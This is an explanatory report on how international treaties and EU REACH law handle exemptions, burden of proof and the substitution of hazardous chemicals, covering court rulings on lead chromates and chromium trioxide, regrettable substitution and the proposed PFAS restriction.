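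The 2025 record supports part of this criticism. The committee had not reviewed some of the uses, and it had judged others unnecessary. However, late requests can still be made in good faith. The committee member from China explained that governments find it easier to collect data once a law requires companies to disclose it, and may ask for an exemption because they are unsure whether they need one. The member from Cameroon said the committee had itself disregarded some well-supported requests the year before. Aerospace companies said the Annex F stage was too short because they first find many possible uses and then rule some out after consulting suppliers.

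The main argument for generous exemptions is that they keep countries in the treaty. A party that expects a ban to harm its farmers or ground its aircraft may decline the listing, and would then have no duty to end any use of the chemical. The American observer said the aim should be to "turn off the tap" in the long run, without trying to minimise every small use. By the committee's 2025 meeting, the conference had listed all 22 pollutants the committee had recommended.

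A failed listing under the Rotterdam Convention makes this argument more plausible. That treaty requires exporters and importers to share information about hazardous chemicals, but does not ban them. Within days of agreeing to eliminate chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, governments failed to agree to list it under the Rotterdam Convention, which has no comparable system of exemptions to offer reluctant countries. The comparison is imperfect, since some delegates worried that the two treaties would overlap, and producing countries have blocked the listing of several other chemicals under Rotterdam. Nobody knows how many countries would have rejected the Stockholm listings if there had been fewer exemptions.

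Wide participation is a good reason to give South Korea four years to replace its foam, because the country has identified the use and begun the work. It is a weaker reason to exempt a use that no government has investigated. Registration removes some unnecessary exemptions, because an exemption closes when no country is registered for it. In 2025 the conference again identified exemptions with no remaining users, in a decision summarised in *Exemptions* (2025) on ECOLEX, a database of environmental law. But a country can register as a precaution, and continued exempted uses make it harder for scientists who measure pollution to tell whether a ban is working.

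Better information could reduce the number of doubtful requests without driving countries away. Committee members suggested contacting industries at the first or second stage of a review, before Annex F, and allowing two years for Annex F when a chemical has many uses. They also began to revise the form on which governments report uses and alternatives. An Irish observer gave an example of why even willing companies can be late. Semiconductor manufacturers had known that UV-328 and another chemical were under review, but a supplier outside the European Union was late in telling them that their products contained these chemicals.

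The committee put this work on the agenda for its meeting in Rome on 21–25 September 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. The agenda also included the continued need for PFOS and for PFOI in medicines. The Stockholm Convention's *Comments on PFOS-PFOSF report* (2026) includes comments from Brazil, Canada, Colombia and Iraq on the draft assessment of PFOS alternatives. The conference is due to decide in 2027 whether the ant bait should keep its open-ended permission.

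## Who must prove that no alternative exists, and how much performance may be lost

Under the ozone and Stockholm treaties, governments decide among themselves how much evidence an exemption needs, but REACH decisions can be challenged in court. In separate cases brought by Sweden and the European Parliament, the EU courts ruled on who must prove that no alternative exists and how certain the proof must be. They also considered how much worse an alternative may perform than the substance it replaces.

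### What an application has to show

Under Article 55 of REACH, authorisation is meant to control the risks of dangerous substances and to progressively replace them with suitable alternatives "where these are economically and technically viable". To serve the second purpose, Article 62(4) requires applicants to submit an analysis of alternatives that describes any relevant research they are doing or planning. If a suitable alternative is available, they must also submit a substitution plan.

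Under Article 60(4), an authorisation requires that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. When judging suitability under Article 60(5), the European Commission must consider all relevant aspects, including whether switching would reduce the overall risk and whether the alternative is feasible for the applicant.

The second condition matters because the first, which weighs benefits against risks, only compares using the substance with not using it. Suppose a pigment brings benefits worth €10 million a year and causes harm valued at €2 million. Its net gain is €8 million, so it easily passes the first condition. But if another pigment would bring €9.5 million in benefits and cause €0.1 million in harm, its net gain would be €9.4 million, and society would be €1.4 million a year better off by switching. Article 60(4) rules out an authorisation when a suitable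 alternative exists, however large the benefits of the old substance, and does not require this calculation.

### The lead chromate authorisation

Lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red are bright, durable pigments that companies used in paint for steel bridges, warning signs and yellow road markings. The EU put both on the authorisation list in 2012 because they can cause cancer and harm reproduction, with a sunset date of 21 May 2015.

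DCC Maastricht, a supplier, applied in November 2013 to sell the two pigments for the same six uses. It said the products that needed them included cranes, farm machinery, tubing for the petrochemical industry, boot covers for cars and containers for pharmaceutical waste. In the public consultation, one participant submitted evidence that alternatives for all six uses were on the EU market, at least under certain conditions.

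When the member states discussed the draft decision, two of them and Norway reported that nobody on their territory used lead chromates in paint for yellow road markings. One had banned that use 20 years earlier. ChemSec, a campaign group, said that Sweden had not used the pigments in paint for 30 years and that many paint companies had publicly confirmed that alternatives existed. This was strong evidence about road markings but weaker evidence about petrochemical tubing, which may have to withstand higher temperatures than a road does. Twenty-three member states voted for the authorisation, three voted against and two abstained.

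The Commission granted it on 7 September 2016 under Article 60(4), with these conditions:

- Users could rely on the authorisation only if no other substance could technically achieve the required colour, opacity, weather resistance or similar performance, and if the use needed that performance.
- DCC Maastricht could sell up to 2,100 tonnes of the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of the red each year.
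- By 30 June 2017, the companies using the pigments had to send the European Chemicals Agency information about alternatives and detailed proof that they needed lead chromates. DCC Maastricht then had until the end of the year to report to the Commission and describe the uses more precisely.
- The authorisation for road markings did not apply in countries that had banned lead chromates for that purpose.

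The review period ended in May 2019 for road markings and for professional painting of metal, and in May 2022 for the other four uses.

In October 2016, four environmental groups asked the Commission to reconsider, arguing that it had clear evidence of alternatives. The Commission refused, according to EVISA (2019), an information service on chemical analysis. Sweden sued the Commission in November 2016. The General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled the authorisation in March 2019. The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the annulment on 25 February 2021.

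### The burden and standard of proof

The Commission accepted that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative is available, but it objected to the standard of proof. The General Court had held that an applicant has not met the burden if uncertainties remain about the lack of alternatives. The Commission called this standard impossible to satisfy, because new information can overturn any scientific assessment.

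The Court of Justice replied that nobody had demanded absolute certainty. The Commission may authorise a use if the remaining uncertainty is negligible, but it must first examine the matter in detail and verify enough reliable information. It may not rely on assumptions that the evidence does not confirm. If the applicant still has not proved its case after that examination, the Commission must refuse authorisation.

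An applicant therefore loses when the Commission cannot tell whether an alternative would work. *The European Court annulled an authorisation*, an article on the 2019 judgment by the environmental law group ClientEarth, includes Frida Hök of ChemSec's point that officials can refuse an authorisation without proving that a safer alternative exists. The Montreal Protocol's Panel had taken a similar position by declaring itself "unable to recommend" a nomination when the data were incomplete.

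The judges did not define "negligible", and had little need to in this case because the Commission's own decision showed its doubts. The standard would be harder to enforce if officials wrote a more confident decision on the same evidence.

### Evidence must come before the authorisation

The Commission also argued that its authorisation was only partial. It said the condition on performance limited the pigments to uses with no alternative, and national authorities would only have to check that companies complied.

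The Court of Justice found that this condition did not limit the authorisation, because it repeated the test in Article 60(4). Each paint maker would have had to decide for itself whether it needed lead chromates, a question the Commission should already have answered. Users had until June 2017, nine months after the authorisation, to prove their need, which confirmed that the Commission still had no answer. The court held that the Commission could not grant an authorisation "before having duly ascertained that there is no available alternative".

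Under this ruling, the Commission may still ask for reports and attach conditions that limit the quantity sold or reduce workers' exposure. But these conditions cannot make up for an applicant's incomplete analysis of alternatives.

### How much worse may an alternative be?

The Commission conceded that alternatives were on the market but said they did not perform as well as lead chromates. It had set the acceptable loss of performance at zero, so it concluded that none was technically feasible. It argued that it had discretion to choose this threshold and that judges could intervene only if it had made a manifest error.

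In paragraph 56 of its judgment, the Court of Justice said that a decision would be unlawful if it required alternatives to involve no loss of performance. REACH contains no such condition, and the Court thought one would be likely to prevent hazardous substances from being replaced and so deprive the regulation of much of its effect.

Suppose a lead chromate road marking keeps its colour for ten years and a substitute keeps it for eight. If the road authority repaints every six years, the difference does not affect drivers, but a zero threshold for performance loss would still exclude the substitute. The threshold is harder to meet when the old product has several strengths, such as shade, opacity and heat resistance, because the substitute must match all of them, even if it outperforms the old product on some.

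The ruling is narrower than it may appear. The judges thought that the 2016 decision showed unresolved doubt and did not really rest on a threshold, so paragraph 56 deals with what would have followed if it had rested on one. They also objected to refusing to accept any loss of performance "as a matter of principle". That wording seems to let an applicant prove that a particular use cannot tolerate a loss, for example because a part would fail a safety test. The court did not say how much loss is acceptable in other cases.

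The European Commission has since explained how applicants should make this argument in a set of questions and answers, *European Court of Justice judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025). It asks them to justify each function they need from the substance and the level of performance they need for each function. The justification may use measurements or a qualitative explanation, but it must be substantial. An applicant who says that customers would reject the alternative needs robust evidence that the applicant could not accommodate the loss of performance, even after explaining to customers why it wants to switch.

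This partly fills a gap in the Stockholm Convention's guidance, which requires "acceptable" efficacy without specifying who must show what is acceptable. Evidence of what customers want is still not enough to establish what performance a use needs, because a buyer who prefers a brighter finish usually does not bear the risk to the workers who apply it.

### Available in general, but not to the applicant

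A large company may already have replaced a substance that a smaller competitor cannot yet afford to give up. In its 2019 judgment, the General Court addressed this situation by separating whether suitable alternatives are available in general from whether they are feasible for the applicant. The European Commission's *Assessment of alternatives*, a note of May 2020, acknowledges that the Commission had not previously considered general availability.

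According to the note, an alternative is available in general if it is safer, technically and economically feasible in the EU, and obtainable there. The law must allow its sale, and either producers must have enough capacity or the technology must be practicable. Success in a laboratory or under exceptional conditions is not enough. The alternative must be ready for the use in question by the sunset date, or by the date of the Commission's decision if the company applied late. A product still in development does not count, even at an advanced stage. The Stockholm Convention's definition of technical feasibility is wider because it includes technology expected in the foreseeable future.

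If an alternative passes this test, the applicant checks whether it is feasible for the applicant's own operations and for the companies it supplies. The table shows the four possible outcomes for an imaginary metal-plating company, assuming that Article 60(4) applies and that the benefits of the company's use outweigh the risk.

| Available in general? | Feasible for the applicant? | Example | Result |
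|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Competitors sell parts with a safer coating, and the company could apply it with affordable changes to its equipment | The Commission must refuse |
| Yes | No | Competitors use the safer coating, but the company needs three years to rebuild its production line | The Commission may authorise the use if the company submits a substitution plan |
| No | No | The safer coating works only in laboratory trials | The Commission may authorise the use without a substitution plan |
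| No | Yes | The company has a safer process that works in its own factory, but nobody else can obtain it | The note gives no clear answer, though Article 60(5) points towards refusal |

The last combination is probably rare. The note addresses the applicant's position only after an alternative has been found to be available in general, so a literal reading would let this company continue. That would be hard to reconcile with Article 60(5), which requires the Commission to consider what is feasible for the applicant.

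A company's substitution plan lists the actions needed to switch and their dates, justifies both, and identifies what might cause delays and how the company could respond. It may include research to make a generally available alternative feasible for that company. A general promise to keep looking for alternatives would not meet this description.

The plan lets a company that has fallen behind catch up without closing. It could also reward the company for the delay, since a competitor that invested early has already paid for its new equipment. Anne-Marie Vass, an official quoted in the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), said that leading the way in substitution should pay off. Whether it pays off depends largely on the length of the timetable, and the note sets no maximum.

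The Commission has used the new test for chrome plating that is partly decorative. *Q&A No 4 Functional chrome plating with decorative character* explains that the Commission asked one applicant, Chemservice, for a substitution plan because there were signs that suitable alternatives were available in the EU. In recent decisions on such plating, the Commission has also asked companies that want a renewal to state the percentage by which they will reduce their use each year. Officials can check those figures more easily than a description of research.

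### Chromium trioxide

Chemservice's application raised the question of proof on a much larger scale. It concerned chromium trioxide, a compound of hexavalent chromium, or chromium(VI), that platers use to give metal a hard or corrosion-resistant surface. The compound causes cancer and genetic mutations. A group of suppliers filed the application in 2015 on behalf of their customers, so it covered well over a thousand workplaces.

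In December 2020 the Commission authorised most of the uses, although the European Parliament had objected the year before. Parliament sued over functional chrome plating, two categories of surface treatment, and the mixing of chemicals for those uses. The Court of Justice annulled these parts of the authorisation on 20 April 2023 in Case C-144/21. The University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023) reprints the judgment in Danish with a summary.

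Part of the case concerned risk. The applicants estimated that 1,590 sites in the EU carried out functional chrome plating, but they had exposure data from 23 companies in seven countries. For the two kinds of surface treatment, with an estimated 374 and 515 sites, they had data from 11 companies. Sites differ in layout, ventilation, automation and the size of the parts they treat, so the judges did not accept that these companies were representative. Without reliable figures for the risk, the Commission could not conclude that the benefits outweighed it.

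The Commission had argued that nobody could expect data from more than 1,500 sites. The court agreed that a supplier may apply for a whole supply chain, but held that a broader application does not lower the burden of proof, since otherwise the broadest applications would face the weakest requirements.

The application was also so broad that the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis could not rule out technically feasible alternatives for a limited number of specific uses. To exclude those uses, the Commission authorised chromium trioxide only where a user needed at least one "key functionality", such as corrosion resistance or adhesion. Each user had to explain this need to the European Chemicals Agency.

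Parliament objected that the list included every function chromium trioxide performed in these uses, so it excluded nothing. The Commission replied that the functions were objective criteria and that separate assessments for each user or product could number in the thousands or even millions. It said this would exceed the agency's capacity, delay action on other chemicals and encourage companies to switch to substances about which less was known. But the court upheld Parliament's complaints about both alternatives and risk.

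The Commission's later guidance suggests that the judgment did not require millions of assessments. Applicants may group products that need similar functions and levels of performance, as long as an inspector can tell which group each product belongs to. Descriptions such as "various items" are too vague. The Commission reviewed its other pending applications and found that 12 did not comply, mostly because the applicants had not justified the functions or level of performance they claimed to need. It asked them for more information.

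The warning about capacity was better founded. By May 2025 the Commission reported considerable delays because it had received far more applications than it could handle. But its own approach had contributed to the backlog, since many companies had relied on the joint authorisation and some of them needed a new application once the court annulled it.

### From authorisation to restriction

The Commission responded in October 2023, six months after the judgment, by asking the European Chemicals Agency to prepare a restriction as another way to control chromium(VI). Sagentia, a consultancy, says the aim was to avoid a wave of applications that regulators could not process. The Commission continued to grant authorisations in the meantime, including one for chromium trioxide to Dornbracht, a German company, on 15 November 2023 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2023).

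The agency published its proposal in 2025. According to ChemLinked, a regulatory information service, the proposal groups uses into categories, sets limit values and gives companies that do not yet comply 18 months to improve their protective measures. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, says the restriction could replace the authorisation requirement for these substances.

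Authorisation requires each applicant to show that it has no suitable alternative. Under the proposed restriction, a company that met the limits could apparently keep using chromium(VI) without showing this. The agency would instead consider alternatives when assessing the restriction's economic effects. Workers might be better protected, especially if the limits applied sooner than the Commission could process hundreds of applications. But companies would probably be under less pressure to replace chromium(VI), except where meeting the limits cost more than switching.

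The change was not complete by autumn 2026. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis had agreed a draft opinion on restricting 13 chromium(VI) compounds, and the consultation on it ran from 17 June to 17 August, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU to tighten restrictions on hundreds of hazardous chemicals under updated plan* reports that the Commission still listed the restriction as in preparation in July. The agency's committees were also still working through applications, and at their March meetings they adopted five authorisation opinions and agreed 11 draft opinions, all 11 on chromium(VI), according to CDX's *ECHA Committees Advance Chromium VI and Octocrylene Dossiers* (2026).

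### Few refusals and an uncertain effect on substitution

The Commission has rarely refused an authorisation. Its first refusal came in February 2019, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman's *Key REACH authorization judgments offer lessons for companies*. In *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission*, written for the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, Hunter (2021) counted almost 200 applications and only a few rejections.

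Campaigners see this as proof of leniency. In an open letter after the appeal judgment, ClientEarth's *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*, two groups called the lead chromate decision "the tip of the iceberg". The two annulments partly support them, because in both cases the Commission authorised uses despite doubts recorded in its own documents. The refusal rate is weaker evidence. Companies that could easily switch had little reason to pay for an application, so those that applied were probably the ones that would find switching hardest.

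For the same reason, the number of authorisations does not measure how much substitution REACH has caused. The count leaves out any company that changed its process before the sunset date. Expired authorisations are not reliable evidence of substitution either. DCC Maastricht did not seek to renew its authorisation for road markings or professional metal painting, perhaps because demand had fallen or its customers had found alternatives. Nobody sought to renew Chemservice's authorisation for treating tin-plated steel either, but in that case individual companies had obtained their own authorisations for the same use. A better measure would track the tonnage each industry used before and after the sunset date, and compare the change with that for similar substances that needed no authorisation.

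The Commission could have clarified the tests in the revision of REACH that it abandoned in April 2026. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's proposals, had rejected a first version in September 2025. According to the National Law Review, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall said that reopening REACH would not be appropriate while companies needed legal certainty. The Commission instead plans to amend the regulation's annexes, which it can do with a vote of the member states.

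Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. The same article reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society. These counts do not prove that lobbying caused the decision. As of October 2026, the rules on proof and performance still depend on the two judgments and the Commission's guidance.

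### Can an applicant be trusted to look for alternatives?

An applicant usually knows more than anyone else about what its product must do, which substitutes it has tested and why they failed. It also has the most to gain from reporting that nothing else works. This conflict of interest is greatest when the applicant supplies the substance, as DCC Maastricht did, because a paint maker could switch pigments and stay in business, but the pigment's supplier would lose the sale.

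Putting the burden of proof on the applicant is sensible. If officials had to prove that an alternative existed, a company could win by withholding its test results. Under the present rule, missing evidence counts against the company, so it has a reason to disclose what it knows. However, it can still choose which substitutes to test and how hard to try.

The Commission therefore needs information from others. Makers of alternatives can describe their products in the public consultation. They have good reason to take part, but also to exaggerate, and they may not know the conditions in the applicant's factory. For lead chromates, some of the most useful evidence came from governments whose countries had managed without the pigments for years. An authority cannot count on such evidence for every use, particularly when a new industry has developed around one substance.

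Outside evidence also has little effect if officials do not act on it. The Commission knew about the road markings before it granted the 2016 authorisation. Sweden had to sue to enforce the burden of proof, and the final judgment came almost six years after the sunset date. A small company that makes a safer pigment could hardly afford to wait that long for customers.

Delay is the more serious weakness, because a company that applied in time may continue until the Commission decides. When the General Court annulled the lead chromate authorisation in 2019, it wanted the annulment to take effect immediately to protect health. But the annulment made DCC Maastricht's application pending again, so the company could keep selling, without the limits on tonnage and for two uses that would otherwise have ended in May 2019. The Commission admitted on appeal that it had earlier misunderstood this effect.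 The Court of Justice corrected the problem by keeping the old conditions in force until the Commission made a new decision.

For chromium trioxide, the court kept the conditions of the annulled authorisation in force for only one year. The Commission missed that deadline, and the conditions lapsed on 20 April 2024. In May 2025, more than seven years after the sunset date, companies covered by the original application could still use the substance without being bound by those conditions. A company that now files its own application does not get this protection. If the Commission refuses the original application, that company must stop using the substance until it has its own authorisation.

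Under the Montreal Protocol, a government cannot produce or import a substance for a particular use until its nomination succeeds, so it has a strong reason to submit good evidence on time. Under REACH, by contrast, an applicant that filed before the deadline can keep using the substance until the Commission decides, so it can benefit from delay even if its evidence is poor. The burden of proof determines who loses when the Commission decides, but does little to speed up the decision.

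## When an alternative counts as safer

In the chromium trioxide case, the European Commission warned that strict tests could encourage companies to switch to substances about which less was known. That is one route to regrettable substitution. Whether officials can prevent it depends partly on what they mean by "safer", which can refer to three comparisons with the original:

- **Lower hazard of the same kind:** the alternative does less of the damage for which governments controlled the original. A refrigerant that leaves ozone alone passes this comparison even if it is explosive.
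- **Lower overall risk in use:** the alternative causes less harm in total, counting every hazard and how much of the substance reaches people and the environment.
- **No new kind of harm:** the alternative does no serious damage of a kind that the original did not do.

An alternative may be safer in one way and more dangerous in another. Ammonia cools large cold stores without depleting ozone, but it is toxic, so replacing a CFC with it introduces a new harm. The overall risk may still be lower if trained staff run the plant and few people live nearby.

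### What each system's text requires

The Montreal Protocol's essential-use test only requires alternatives to be acceptable for the environment and health, without comparing them with the substance they would replace or specifying which harms count. The treaty is more precise about hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which deplete ozone less than CFCs do. From 1996, Article 2F required parties to try to limit HCFCs to uses with no "more environmentally suitable" alternative. When choosing among HCFCs, parties also had to try to minimise ozone depletion, in addition to meeting other environmental, safety and economic considerations. The article therefore gives priority to ozone and leaves governments to judge the other considerations.

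The Stockholm Convention's 2009 guidance defines a "safer alternative" as one that either reduces the potential for harm or "has not been shown to meet" the Annex D criteria for persistent organic pollutants. This definition is weak because a chemical that nobody has studied would qualify under the second condition alone.

The rest of the guidance is stricter and covers all three comparisons. An alternative should not meet the Annex D criteria, which test for the same kind of hazard. Governments should also try to ensure that it has no other seriously worrying properties, such as causing cancer or disrupting hormones, and that its risk in use is "considerably lower". But the Review Committee admits that a full risk assessment may be impossible. It closes by advising parties to confirm at least that they are not replacing one persistent pollutant with another, or with a chemical that raises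 concern about significant risk.

Article 60(5)(a) of REACH requires the Commission to consider whether switching to an alternative would bring "reduced overall risks to human health and the environment", given the measures available to manage those risks. A new kind of harm counts towards the total but does not by itself disqualify an alternative. Since the applicant has to prove that no suitable alternative exists, it would presumably also have to prove that a proposed replacement is no safer.

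### From CFCs to HFOs

Two measures help compare refrigerants. Ozone-depletion potential is the ozone a tonne of gas destroys, relative to a tonne of CFC-11. Global warming potential is the warming a tonne causes over 100 years, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. HFCs and hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) contain no chlorine or bromine, so their ozone-depletion potential is effectively zero. The other figures below come from the Protocol's annexes, except the warming potential of HFO-1234yf, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published in 2013.

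| Gas | Ozone depletion | Warming | Known when users or governments accepted it | Harm that brought later controls or proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 | About 1930: low toxicity and not flammable | Ozone depletion |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | 1990: depletes ozone and warms the climate | The same ozone depletion, at a lower level |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | Early 1990s: warms the climate | Warming |
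| HFO-1234yf | 0 | Below 1 | About 2010: mildly flammable and forms a lasting acid | Persistence and possible toxicity of that acid |

CFC-12 was itself a safer alternative to refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when a refrigerator leaked. None of the three comparisons would have revealed its main danger, because nobody suspected that CFCs could damage the ozone layer until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the chemistry in 1974.

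Governments knew about HCFC-22's faults when they accepted it. In 1990 they described HCFCs as transitional substances, and in 1992 they agreed to phase them out. The warming caused by HFC-134a was also known by 1990, when the IPCC's first report put its warming potential at 1,200, close to the figure in the table. But HFC-134a solved the problem the Montreal Protocol was written to solve, and the parties set no limit on it until the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

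In many air conditioners, the change from HCFCs to HFCs increased the refrigerant's warming potential. R-410A, an equal mixture of two HFCs, replaced HCFC-22 in much new equipment and has a warming potential of about 2,090, based on the Protocol's figures.

HFOs break down quickly, so they barely warm the climate. However, HFO-1234yf breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which persists in water. The Panel lists TFA as a breakdown product of HFC-134a too, although a tonne of HFO-1234yf produces much more of it. On 5 June 2026 the EU's Committee for Risk Assessment supported classifying TFA as very persistent, very mobile and toxic to reproduction, in the category for substances presumed to harm people. The Commission makes the final decision, according to the National Law Review's *Latest Updates on Per- and Polyfluorinated Substances (PFAS)* (2026).

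Screening for persistent organic pollutants would probably miss TFA. It moves with water and does not build up much in fish, so it would probably fall short of Annex D's threshold for bioaccumulation. A government that relied only on this screening could approve a chemical that releases TFA.

### From short-chain to medium-chain chlorinated paraffins

Chlorinated paraffins are carbon chains with chlorine attached. Short chains have 10 to 13 carbon atoms and medium chains have 14 to 17. The Stockholm Convention's parties listed the short chains for elimination in 2017, and manufacturers turned to the medium ones, which do similar jobs. IPEN (2023), a network of environmental groups, reported that production of medium chains had exceeded that of short chains by 2023, and that researchers often found medium chains at higher concentrations than short ones in the environment. It also said that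 studies linked medium chains to harm to the liver, kidneys and thyroid.

The parties listed the medium chains in 2025, with many exemptions, eight years after the short chains. In 2017 the Review Committee had not yet screened the medium chains against Annex D, so under the guidance's definition they could have counted as "safer" simply because nobody had shown otherwise.

The switch to medium-chain paraffins is a clearer case of regrettable substitution than the move to HFCs. Medium-chain paraffins do the same kind of harm as the banned chemicals they replaced, whereas HFCs do not harm ozone but cause a different problem. The structure of medium-chain paraffins was a reason to expect this, since they differ from the banned chemicals mainly in having a few more carbon atoms. IPEN asked the committee not to accept long-chain paraffins as the next replacement. It recommended options outside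 this chemical family, such as bio-based metalworking fluids, machining without fluid, and barriers that protect products from fire. It also claimed that safer alternatives existed for every use, which many governments did not accept in 2025.

### The proposed EU restriction on PFAS

The EU's proposed restriction on PFAS would control a whole family of chemicals, including some that companies adopted to protect the ozone layer. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed an almost complete ban in 2023 (onvista, *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor*, 2026). Estimates of the number of PFAS range from about 10,000 to 14,000.

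The proposal identifies PFAS by structure and largely follows the 2021 definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Broadly, a PFAS has at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, with no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached to it. HFC-134a and HFO-1234yf, which replaced the ozone-depleting gases CFC-12 and HCFC-22, meet the definition. The older gases do not, because their only carbon atom also carries chlorine.

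The Committee for Risk Assessment adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026. According to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA, 2026), the committee confirmed the hazards of PFAS, including persistence and mobility, and concluded that existing rules do not control emissions well enough. It favoured a full ban on scientific grounds (Linklaters, *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*). In its view, derogations would add emissions with uncontrolled risks. If legislators grant them anyway, the committee wants conditions such as consumer labels, site management plans and emissions reports.

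CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* reports that the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis agreed its draft opinion on 10 March. The committee supported a PFAS ban with derogations for particular uses. According to specchemonline's *ECHA committees support PFAS restriction*, a derogation would need evidence that alternatives were unavailable and an assessment of costs and benefits.

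The committee kept this approach in its final opinion, adopted on 19 November. It considered 18 months generally suitable for companies to switch, Greenberg Traurig reports, but could not specify every derogation that might be needed. It had not examined eight sectors in detail, including machinery, printing, military equipment and some medical products, and recommended a temporary derogation for all uses in these sectors until they have been evaluated. It also lacked the information to weigh the costs and benefits of the extra measures to limit emissions, according to ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026).

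Missing evidence about alternatives would therefore help users in those eight sectors, at least for a time, whereas under REACH authorisation it counts against the applicant. The difference is understandable, because a restriction binds thousands of companies that never applied for anything, but those companies then have less reason to disclose what alternatives they have.

As of 1 December 2026, only the committees' opinions on the restriction had been adopted. The Commission is expected to draft the legal text within three months for a vote by the member states. It may depart from the committees' advice if it gives reasons. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for legislation. In June, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall again suggested a strict ban on consumer uses while allowing critical industrial ones under tight conditions.

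### Halon 1301 in aircraft

Halon 1301 protects aircraft engines and cargo holds from fire. According to the Panel, its ozone-depletion potential is 10 to 17, the highest of any chemical in use. Airlines depend on recycled halon, and the Panel's fire suppression committee now expects the available supply to run out in 2035, give or take four years.

To estimate that date, the committee put the world's total stock at about 31,700 tonnes, of which only some 4,200 to 8,600 tonnes could supply users who need more. It then ran 20 scenarios with different stocks and leakage rates, which gave dates from 2030 to 2042. Removing those with implausible leakage narrowed the range to 2031–2039, compared with 2030–2049 in its 2022 estimate. The date keeps moving closer because owners refill leaking systems from the available supply, while most halon stays inside other equipment. The aviation industry's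 figures imply that new aircraft alone will need about 175 tonnes a year.

The committee knows of no new extinguishing agents in development and expects none on the market for at least ten years. The main candidates among existing agents are 2-BTP and its blend with carbon dioxide:

- **Hand-held extinguishers:** 2-BTP already replaces another halon in those on new aircraft. In its March draft, the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis proposed a 12-year derogation from the PFAS ban for this use.
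- **Cargo holds:** the blend is the only candidate, and the draft proposed no derogation for it. The Panel's report is inconsistent about whether American regulators have listed the blend as acceptable or only proposed to.

(The final opinion had not been published by 1 December, so its treatment of these uses was still unclear.)

Twelve years is a short time in aviation, where an aircraft model takes more than ten years to design and may be built for 20, and each plane may fly for 30. An extinguishing agent chosen at the start of the design could therefore be needed for 60 years. A manufacturer has little reason to design a cargo hold around a chemical that the EU may soon ban.

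The International Civil Aviation Organization had barred halon from the cargo holds of new aircraft designs after 2024. The Panel reports that the organisation removed this deadline in 2025 and will develop a new one. Industry representatives told the fire suppression committee that they intend to use halon 1301 in the next generation of aircraft and to seek an essential-use exemption for new production. The committee did not endorse these plans, and it believes that existing stocks still rule out an exemption in the near term, as they did for the early halon nominations. Governments discussed the problem at the Montreal Protocol's working group in 2026, according to IISD, which reports on treaty negotiations.

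Whether 2-BTP is safer than halon 1301 depends on what "safer" means. 2-BTP does far less damage to ozone, but it breaks down into TFA, which is a new harm. A rough calculation suggests that switching to 2-BTP would reduce overall risk. In one of the committee's central scenarios, aircraft release about 300 tonnes of halon each year, or 12% of the 2,476 tonnes installed. At an ozone-depletion potential of 10, that does as much damage to ozone as 3,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Releasing the same amount of 2-BTP would add TFA, but it would be a small source compared with the EU's other fluorinated gases. The EEB's *Overlap is not duplication* summarises a study for three campaign groups, which found that EU law still allows the use of up to 40,000 tonnes of PFAS gases each year.

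This favours a derogation for the blend if it passes its safety tests. It does not show that the PFAS proposal caused the shortage of alternatives, since researchers had been looking for an alternative for about 30 years. Governments should be cautious about the industry's account, because keeping halon suits manufacturers that would otherwise have to certify a new system.

### Judging by class or comparing many hazards

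One response to regrettable substitution is to judge substances by class. Had the Stockholm Convention listed short-chain and medium-chain paraffins together in 2017, manufacturers could not have moved from one to the other. The argument is stronger for PFAS, which are so numerous that regulators would never catch up at one listing every eight years. According to onvista, the European Court of Auditors found that companies have not registered most PFAS, so the EU knows little about their dangers.

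A class ban can also encourage companies to look for a different technology. Since 2026, EU rules have barred all fluorinated gases from the insulating foam of new household and commercial refrigerators. Some manufacturers are exploring vacuum panels, and a few appliances already use them without foam.

The main drawback of defining a class by structure is that its chemicals may have very different effects. The OECD noted that the term PFAS "does not inform whether a compound is harmful or not". Definitions also differ between governments. Maine's covers many HFCs and HFOs, while West Virginia's excludes all gases. The Panel objects that broad definitions treat short-lived gases like the most toxic PFAS. This is a fair criticism of calling the gases themselves "forever chemicals", but it is less convincing for those that turn into TFA. The Panel published its report in May, before the risk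 committee's opinion on TFA.

Uncertainty about a class of chemicals can also keep older ones in use. The Panel reports that nuclear plants are still installing recycled HFC-227ea, a strong greenhouse gas, because their operators doubt the long-term supply of a replacement that counts as a PFAS. Companies in other industries say they are delaying investment, though some of them would gain from a weaker restriction. Chemours, a chemical company, has backed car makers' requests for more time to replace the gases in vehicle air conditioning, according to Climate Control News' *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension* (2026).

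A class restriction is also slow to prepare. The formal evaluation of PFAS took almost five and a half years, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, and still left eight sectors for later.

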